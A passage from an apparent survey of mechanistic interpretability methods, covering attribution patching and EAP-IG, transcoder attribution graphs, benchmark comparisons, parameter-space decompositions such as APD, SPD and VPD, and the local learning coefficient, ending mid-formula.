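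Attribution patching's straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose M equals a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 after that, and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers M from 1 to 0, but attribution patching gives the component a score of zero because the slope at a = 3 is zero.

Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. With five steps, a takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, where the slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.2, which gives an estimate of (0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true value of −1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, does this for every edge by blending the two prompts' token vectors and computing the gradient at each blend. Five steps are usually enough.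 EAP-IG also works when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output. Plain attribution patching can't use that metric because the KL divergence always has zero gradient on the clean prompt.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG's circuits at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching (EAP), though exact patching sometimes beat both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer gap. With 5% of edges, EAP-IG's circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 and never fell below 0.3, while plain EAP's fell below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases.

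### How this differs from scoring a weight

Both kinds of score use gradients, so they can be compared on a single connection. Let w be the weight from input j to output k of a layer. Its diagonal Fisher is the average of (aⱼsₖ)², where aⱼ is the input and sₖ is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the output. The attribution of the same connection is w(aⱼ′ − aⱼ)gₖ, where aⱼ′ is the input on the corrupted prompt and gₖ is the derivative of the chosen metric with respect to the same output.

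If aⱼ is 2 on both prompts, the attribution is zero, even if the Fisher is large. Such a connection may be essential for reading any sentence, but it doesn't help distinguish Mary from John. If aⱼ falls from 2 to 0, with w = 0.5 and gₖ = 3, the attribution is −3, which means that corrupting the connection lowers the logit difference by about 3. A connection that favours "John" gets the opposite sign. The Fisher squares the gradient, so it can't distinguish connections that favour "John" from those that favour "Mary".

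Some of this advantage comes from the choice of metric, since one could also differentiate the logit difference with respect to a weight and keep the sign. The contrast between prompts is harder to reproduce with weights. An activation's value on the other prompt is a natural replacement, but a weight is the same on both prompts, so the experimenter has to choose a value such as zero or an average, and the result depends on that choice.

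### Features instead of neurons

Attention heads and neurons are convenient units for patching, but each may take part in many functions. Proponents of this view deal with superposition by training a second network to break activations down into features, then looking for circuits among those features instead.

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of feature values f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), and approximates x as x̂ = W_dec f. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values, so only a few features are active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

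The pentagon shows why this can undo superposition. When only feature 1 is active, the readings along the five arrows are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Keeping readings above 0.5 and setting the rest to zero gives 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the original feature values. A sparse autoencoder relies on few features being active at once, which is also what makes superposition possible.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes them. A transcoder can stand in for an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token's vector separately, because it reads the layer's input and predicts its output through sparse features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is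 the sum of what the features of all layers up to and including ℓ write to it.

They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. About 88 features were active per token, and the average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. With the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than average because it used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% probability.

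### Attribution graphs

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. They run the model on one prompt, add a correction at each layer to cancel the transcoder's error, and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token's position reads from the others. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers. The result gives exactly the original output, and every direct effect of one feature on another is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

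A = aₛ · w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the virtual weight from s to t, summed over the paths between them. Adding up a feature's incoming edges gives its value before the threshold.

The factor aₛ removes much of the interference that makes virtual weights hard to read. In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is active, 20 of the 25 virtual weights start from inactive features and contribute nothing. Four of the remaining five lead to features that stay below the threshold, so the graph contains a single edge. Interference can still affect the readings when several features are active, but there is far less of it.

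Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph contains a separate path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, which raise the score of "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, typically removing 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour.

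They then checked the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good evidence that the graphs capture real dependencies. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

The activations of the same features can also help identify which weights to examine. Ameisen and colleagues often found the virtual weights between all pairs of features hard to interpret. When they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5.

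Researchers still disagree about whether learned features are better units than neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that ordinary neurons can also give sparse circuits. A 2025 benchmark also found no advantage for sparse autoencoders.

### How the methods rank

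That benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on the same models and tasks. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of them. It summarizes the resulting faithfulness curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better, and it penalizes circuits for exceeding the full model's performance as well as for falling short of it. The table shows some of the CMD scores.

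| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
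| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | 0.20 | not run |

EAP-IG had the best average results on both measures. Methods that score edges did much better than those that score whole components, since including a component brings in all its outgoing edges. More surprisingly, exact patching sometimes did worse than its own approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because they could only run it on fewer examples, and partly because it tests each edge alone.

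A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a specific concept, such as the carried digit in an addition problem. Replacing the right part of an activation should change the answer exactly as changing the carried digit would. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked 38% of the time on average with features from a sparse autoencoder, 47% with ordinary dimensions of the activations and 54% with directions trained for the purpose. These results are evidence against assuming that a sparse autoencoder finds the variables a model uses, although the test did not cover transcoders.

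Later entries improved on the original results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the scores from four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team got strong CMD scores by discarding edges whose sign changed between samples of the data.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns one score per component by gradient descent. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, replaces most of the signal from components that score too low to be included, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. One training run therefore produces circuits of every size.

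A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the model does, not that they explain the model 5.6 times better. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and also that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. CMD is the better guide for finding circuits that behave like the original model, and Matryoshka, the leaderboard's top method, does badly on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later compared the published Matryoshka circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of components that do the most damage when replaced together. The sum of 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka.

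Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether circuits are specific to a task, a control that the theory-of-mind experiment needed. They scored each circuit by the damage its removal did to its own task minus the average damage to other tasks. Averaged over fifteen combinations of model and task, with more weight on small circuits, JuntaLearner scored 0.48, exact patching of single heads 0.47, EAP 0.45, Matryoshka 0.36 and EAP-IG 0.29. EAP-IG had led the original benchmark, but in one of the three models, removing the heads it ranked highest harmed other tasks more than the intended task for three of the five tasks. Methods based on activations can therefore also pick out components shared between tasks instead of a task-specific circuit, though the better methods do so less.

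High scores do not guarantee that a method has found the right parts. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuits from three EAP-family methods contained only 60–67% of the heads in the known circuit for the indirect-object task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits sometimes scores higher on faithfulness. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found that the circuit for addition varies with the number of digits.

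### What attribution graphs miss

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a graph for one of these prompts would not have shown how the model produces the word in general. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model's answer can depend on one feature suppressing another.

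The replacement model also makes errors, which appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. When a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so it was impossible to trace why the model refused. Even a replacement with small errors may compute its outputs differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the pressure for sparsity can lead a transcoder to replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same output.

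The most serious gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap. Before normalization, the attention score from one position to another is x_qᵀ W x_k, where x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions and W is a weight matrix. Writing each activation as a sum of features turns this score into a sum over pairs of features. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one important feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues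 removed it from the input that determines where the relevant heads attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to remove the feature in roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. The method explains why a position scores highly but doesn't automatically explain why competing positions score lower.

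In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that dozens of attention components can contribute to a single edge between features. They therefore train the model further with a penalty on attention. A model with seven billion weights kept 0.44% of its attention connections, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the sparser models needed up to 100 times fewer edges. However, these circuits were found in the retrained models, and the original models may do the same tasks in another way.

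## The case for learned directions in parameter space

Researchers who use transcoders explain a substitute for part of a model, and those who use sparse post-training explain a changed model. A third group wants to explain the model's original weights. They accept that a single weight is the wrong unit because it can serve many functions, so they look for directions that span many weights.

A network with N weights is a point in parameter space, which has one axis for each weight. A mechanism is a vector in the same space that lists how much the mechanism contributes to each weight. A stored weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.8 from one mechanism and −0.3 from another, and an importance score can only describe the total.

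Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that a network's parameter vector is a natural place to look for its mechanisms, since training builds them by changing that vector. A mechanism's own vector can span several neurons, heads or layers, so researchers don't have to assume that each mechanism stays within one of them. The paper's example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism spread over several layers. Changing the weights along that mechanism's vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but removing the vector should make no difference on all other inputs.

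### Directions from gradients

One way to find such vectors is to use the same gradients as the Fisher matrix without averaging over examples, because averaging can destroy the information that identifies a mechanism. Suppose a network has two weights, and its output depends only on their sum for half of the examples and only on their difference for the other half. With suitable units, the Fisher matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] for each example in the first half and [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] for each example in the second. The average is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Both weights get a score of 1 and the cross terms are zero, just as they would be if each weight had its own function.

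Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, therefore compute a separate Fisher matrix F(xᵢ) for each example. Their method, NPEFF, looks for a set of vectors hⱼ, shared by all the examples, such that

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Each hⱼ is a direction in parameter space, and the coefficient cᵢⱼ measures how much that direction matters for the i-th example. In the network with two weights, the directions would be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The algorithm alternates between improving the coefficients and improving the directions. Several directions can contribute to one example, unlike in gradient clustering, an earlier method that puts each example in a single group.

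Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. A full Fisher matrix for one example would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so they compressed each gradient to between 8,000 and 16,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. They later reversed the projection, assuming that each direction involves relatively few weights.

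Many of the directions corresponded to recognizable kinds of input. For example, one mattered most for trivia questions asking what year someone died. Human raters saw a common theme in the top examples for 90% of the directions they checked from the trivia task and 78% of those from a topic identification task, compared with at most 3% of random groups.

A shared theme doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, so Matena and Raffel also moved the weights along it. On four tasks, this changed the model's output between 12 and 45 times as much on the direction's top examples as on random ones. Directions from gradient clustering gave ratios of about 4 to 33. The top examples were not more sensitive to weight changes in general, so this is better evidence of selective damage than the theory-of-mind experiment. The weights can move either way along a direction, and Matena and Raffel reported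 whichever way gave the higher ratio, so the ratios are somewhat inflated.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose the gradients themselves. Their method, L3D, works as follows:

1. Pair each example with another one chosen at random, and measure how far apart the network's two outputs are.
2. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights, treating the second output as fixed.
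3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix, V_in, to get one number for each candidate direction.
4. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch and set the rest to zero.
5. Rebuild the gradient from the numbers that remain with a second learned matrix, V_out, and adjust both matrices to reduce the error.

The columns of V_out are the directions. If the method works, a few of them are enough to rebuild the gradient for any pair of examples.

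On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D recovered one direction for each feature. These directions were nearly parallel to the true ones, although the rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this error to interference when several features are active together, and expect it to shrink in larger networks, which have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the corresponding feature, and moving them far enough switched that output off.

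This was an easy test of separation, because each stored weight in that model belongs to the direction of just one feature. Scoring the weights separately on data for each feature could probably have found the same groups. Chrisman and colleagues therefore trained a second toy model, with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, where each output is a different weighted sum of all the inputs. In this model, each weight leading to an output is used for several inputs. L3D still found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the coefficients they read off those directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

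A third model had 30 features in six groups of five. The features in each group were always active or inactive together, and L3D found one direction for each group. A fourth model used four hidden layers to compute the squares of five inputs. L3D again found a direction for each input, but the error rose to 32%. Much of this error probably came from the 10% rule, which allows an average of only half a direction per example when there are five directions.

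The results on real models are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues used L3D to split one attention block of an eight-million-weight story-writing model into 100 directions, with an error of 40%. Many of the directions had an interpretable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", but they had no known circuits to check these against. L3D relies on gradients at the trained weights, so, like attribution patching, it can miss a mechanism whose effect appears only after a large change.

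NPEFF and L3D both find directions along which a change in the network's weights would affect its output. These directions need not add up to the weights, so although a researcher can use them to disturb a function, they don't show which part of the existing weights performs it.

### Dividing up the weights

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, addresses this directly. It learns a set of parameter components that meet three requirements:

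- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Any given input needs only a few of them.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it uses as few layers and as few directions within a layer as possible.

The first requirement ties the components to the network itself, not just to its behaviour. The second pushes the components to specialize in different roles. The third discourages components that combine several mechanisms, and so rules out leaving the whole network as a single component.

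For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the k highest-scoring components and runs the network with only those weights. Training adjusts the components so that this output matches the original network's. Other terms in the training loss push the full set of components to sum to the original weights and penalize complex components.

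On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true directions (1 means parallel), but they were about 11% too short. A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons, so each neuron takes part in several functions. APD found a component for each function. It did so again when the neurons were split between two layers, though with more errors.

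APD proved hard to use beyond toy models. Every component is as large as the entire network, so 1,000 components need 1,000 times the memory. The researcher must also guess k, and a poor guess gives the wrong components.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both parts of the method. Their version, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

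W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, U_c and V_c. It measures how strongly the layer's input points along V_c and writes that amount along U_c. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such terms that can add up to it, but SPD may use more. In the pentagon, W is a two-by-five matrix of rank 2, so a standard method such as singular value decomposition returns at most two parts, while SPD can return five, one for each feature.

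SPD also replaces the fixed k with a learned causal importance. For each input, a small auxiliary network predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. A g of 1 means the subcomponent must stay at full strength, and a g of 0 means that multiplying it by anything from 0 to 1 should not change the output. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and penalizes any resulting change in the output. A separate penalty pushes as many g values as possible towards zero.

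Unlike a Fisher score, causal importance belongs to a direction instead of a weight, has a separate value for each input, and concerns removing the subcomponent, which can be a large change.

On the toy models with five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten, SPD recovered the directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the true ones. On the network with 50 neurons, SPD and APD both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. But APD also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, whereas SPD kept it as a single mechanism that every function uses.

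Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was poorly chosen. Yet SPD also split the output matrix into roughly 100 parts when they set the penalty on g too high. They had reason to reject that result, because its reconstruction errors were much larger. Even so, two related methods decomposed the same small network differently, and the researchers had been unsure beforehand which decomposition was right.

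### Choosing ablations adversarially

Braun and colleagues extended SPD to a small language model in their 2026 paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importances but changes the test for whether subcomponents rated unimportant really are unimportant.

Testing every combination matters because a lookup table could pass a test that only removes all the unimportant components together. A decomposition could create a separate component for each training example that reproduces the right output, and mark it as important only for that example. Removing all the other components would then leave the output unchanged. If some of them may stay switched on, their outputs interfere and the lookup table fails the test. Under the same test, two parts that cancel each other both count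 as important.

Random combinations can miss problems that a deliberate search would find. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents can each change a token's score, 50 by +0.1 and 50 by −0.1. With random strengths between 0 and 1, the effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a change of about 0.3. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones changes the score by 5. During training, VPD uses gradient ascent to search for such damaging combinations and penalizes the change in output they cause. It also uses random combinations. To discourage subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms, it adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important.

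The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into as many as 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important. On average, the model needed 205 of those 10,000, or 2.1%, at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the percentage of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

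| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with a causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

The loss rises by 0.24 when the model runs on about 2% of its subcomponents. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even this small rise cancels the gains from most of the training compute. By the same measure, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder raised the loss to what about 10% of GPT-4's training compute would achieve, though the difference in size between the models makes this a rough comparison.

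VPD does much worse on the strict test. The output moved by 0.83 nats when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, by 3.8 nats after 80 steps, and by 40 nats after 320. The model still depends heavily on some combinations of subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant.

### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the same model. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or total parameters. This comparison somewhat favoured VPD, because the loss measures the final output, which VPD is trained to preserve, whereas standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When Braun and colleagues gave the methods the same objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, though it still performed better than the transcoders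 when the test differed from the training objective.

The researchers also asked a language model to pick out the one text in a group that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. This is easier when the other texts have something in common. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoder features once the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1.

VPD's advantage was clearer when Braun and colleagues changed the number of available subcomponents. They ran it with between half and four times the original number, and the number in use stayed about the same. This suggests that this count reflects something about the network. A larger transcoder tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so what it finds depends on the size the researcher chose. NPEFF's directions also split when Matena and Raffel allowed more of them.

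### Attention across several heads

Attention was the main gap in attribution graphs, and VPD applies to attention matrices just as it does to any others. The query matrix produces a query vector at each position, the key matrix produces a key vector, and the attention score between two positions depends on how well the query from one matches the key from the other. Splitting both matrices into subcomponents turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents.

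In the model's second layer, VPD found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, that together produce attention to the previous token in several heads. One of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head and treat it as the unit that performs this function. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents made little difference. Removing only the pair's contribution to the attention score eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it. The function therefore belongs to a direction that spans several heads rather than to a single head.

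The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention back to the last boundary in the text. Since a subcomponent can take part in more than one function, describing a circuit requires showing how the important subcomponents connect as well as listing them. Braun and colleagues show these connections with attribution graphs, which they build from gradients much as Ameisen and colleagues did for features. For the prompt "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her", the graph has 150 subcomponents. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and another starts from the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. The graph for "The prince lost" shares 95 of the 150 subcomponents, including the path from the verb but not the one for femaleness.

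Graphs that only have to work under ordinary ablation are much smaller. Braun and colleagues take this as evidence that other methods for finding subnetworks leave out much of the computation.

### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent performs a known function, changing it should change that function and little else. Braun and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They chose an MLP subcomponent that is important on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its input vector and replaced its output vector with one that strongly promoted the letter "o". The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

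The hand edit was compared with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the same weight matrix that were trained to do the same job while leaving other predictions alone. With ten training examples, the adapters disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed predictions on general text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

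The edit shows that the subcomponent's label is accurate enough to act on, a standard that few importance scores meet. But it is a single favourable case. Braun and colleagues say they picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them.

### Sparse factors without a learned selector

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to split a matrix that takes much less computation. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) approximates W by a product AB, where most entries of both A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few positions in the layer's input and writes to a few positions in its output. The algorithm chooses A and B to reproduce the layer's output on a small sample of text. Researchers can then rank the units with attribution patching and ablate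 them, as they would with features.

When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a modified VPD needed about a million. At equal loss, SWD's circuits preserved the model's behaviour on four standard tasks with fewer connections. The results were similar for single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights.

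They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated across layers and the loss reached 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero entries brought it down to 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' approach, had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as many tokens.

The count of connections favours SWD by design. A rank-one subcomponent from VPD normally touches every input and output of its matrix, or 3,840 connections for the matrix that Yan and colleagues replaced, whereas an SWD unit touches only a few. As a control, they compared SWD with exact factorizations that use dense vectors, and these needed more connections. This confirms that sparsity explains the smaller count but doesn't show that SWD's units are closer to the network's real mechanisms.

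SWD also drops VPD's requirement that each input should need only a few components, which is what makes those components candidates for mechanisms. It produces convenient units for a circuit search, and the search must then identify which ones matter. The full replacement also has different weights from the original after the adjustment, so it has the same weakness as other replacement models.

### Can the approach scale?

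The most obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Braun and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model with only 67 million weights, while Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. VPD also seems difficult to train. When Yan and colleagues applied the original version to their GPT-2 matrix, it improved only after much longer training and then stopped improving before it matched the other methods. They had to give it a different objective to include it in the comparison of circuits.

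These methods now need less computation, however. APD was difficult to apply to a toy network of more than two layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers, and researchers applied VPD to a complete language model the following year. Researchers also rarely need every mechanism. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that needs much less computation because it recovers only the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of data. This suits the search for a particular circuit, but it gives up the approach's original aim of accounting for all the weights.

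Deciding how strict the test should be is harder. VPD's failure after 320 steps might mean that its components are wrong, or that the test is too severe, because a search with enough steps can add up many tiny amounts of harmless interference, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. Braun and colleagues have no principled way to decide how many steps a good decomposition should survive. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. That is sensible for editing a model, but then what counts as "causally important" depends partly on what the researcher intends to do.

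### Does the network use its weights sparsely?

All of these methods except SWD assume that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input. If every input needed every mechanism, ablation would never reveal a mechanism that could be removed, and there would be no basis for telling mechanisms apart. Braun and colleagues take this assumption for granted and add that one must first accept that mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

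The assumption makes the answer depend on the data. L3D merged each group of five features in the third toy model because those features always occurred together. A data set in which they occurred separately might have produced 30 directions. Treating functions that the network always uses together as a single function works for describing the network on its training data, but is less convincing for predicting what it will do on unusual inputs.

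VPD's results suggest that a language model is sparse enough for the approach to be useful, since 2% of the subcomponents account for most of the computation on a given token. But some subcomponents, like those for previous-token attention, are important on almost every token. The methods are least useful for these, because they separate mechanisms by observing when each one can be removed.

### Do mechanisms add up?

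If components sum to the network's weights, mechanisms share weights by addition. When two functions need different values for the same weight, each component can hold its own value, and the stored weight is the total. This lets the approach handle cases where a single score fails. The toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons shows that a decomposition can recover each component's contribution.

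Splitting a weight into a sum doesn't help when two functions need the same value. In the network that Olah and colleagues described, one weight of 2 doubles both features. Giving each feature a 1 wouldn't work, because each needs the full 2, so a decomposition has to treat the weight as one mechanism that both features use. SPD did something similar when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the toy model of superposition. It found five subcomponents for the five features, plus two that together made up the identity matrix and were important for nearly every input. Finding a shared mechanism is enough if the doubling counts as one function, but identifying a separate circuit for each feature also requires looking at how the shared part connects to the others.

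The more serious doubt is whether the components' effects add up, even when the components sum exactly to the network's weights. A network applies nonlinear functions between its matrices, so two components acting together can have an effect that neither has alone. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the squaring network along several directions at once, the outputs changed largely independently. In GPT-2, Yan and colleagues found that the contributions of units that act after an MLP layer's nonlinearity were nearly uncorrelated, but units that act before it interacted more broadly.

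Braun and colleagues report preliminary signs that VPD's subcomponents interact more simply than they could in the worst case. They acknowledge that their attribution graphs reduce each interaction to a single number. The graphs show which subcomponents influence which, but they are not enough to compute the model's output without running the model.

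## The case for measuring the loss landscape around groups of weights

Saliency, the Fisher matrix and the directions that NPEFF and L3D find all come from derivatives at a single point, the trained weights. A fourth group of researchers argues that these derivatives miss structure that is only visible further from that point. They shift a group of weights, such as an attention head, many times by small random amounts and measure how the loss varies across the neighbourhood.

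Their approach comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same output. Such models have settings where the Fisher matrix is singular, meaning it shows zero sensitivity in some directions. Classical statistics usually assumes this doesn't happen, but most machine learning models are singular, according to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

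### When every second derivative is zero

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the input is always 1 and the correct output is 0, the squared error is (ab)². At a = b = 0, the slope is zero and so is every entry of the Hessian, including the cross terms. Someone looking only at second derivatives would conclude that both weights can move freely.

Either weight can move on its own without raising the loss, but moving both to 0.5 raises it to 0.0625. The points with zero loss form a cross, so the network has less freedom than the Hessian implies. The interaction between the weights appears only in the fourth-order term, which even Optimal Brain Surgeon omits.

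### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures this freedom without relying on derivatives. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss is less than ε above its trained value. The coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε does:

λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε goes to 0.

With a single weight and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is proportional to ε^½ and λ is ½. A loss of 100w² gives a shorter region but the same λ. The coefficient therefore counts how many directions the loss constrains, whereas the Fisher measures how tightly it constrains them.

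Each ordinary weight contributes ½ to λ, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The table compares 2λ with the rank of the Hessian (the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature) for some two-weight losses at a = b = 0.

| Loss | Rank of the Hessian | λ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a² | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a⁴ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| a²b² | 0 | ½ | 1 |

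Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They draw settings w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

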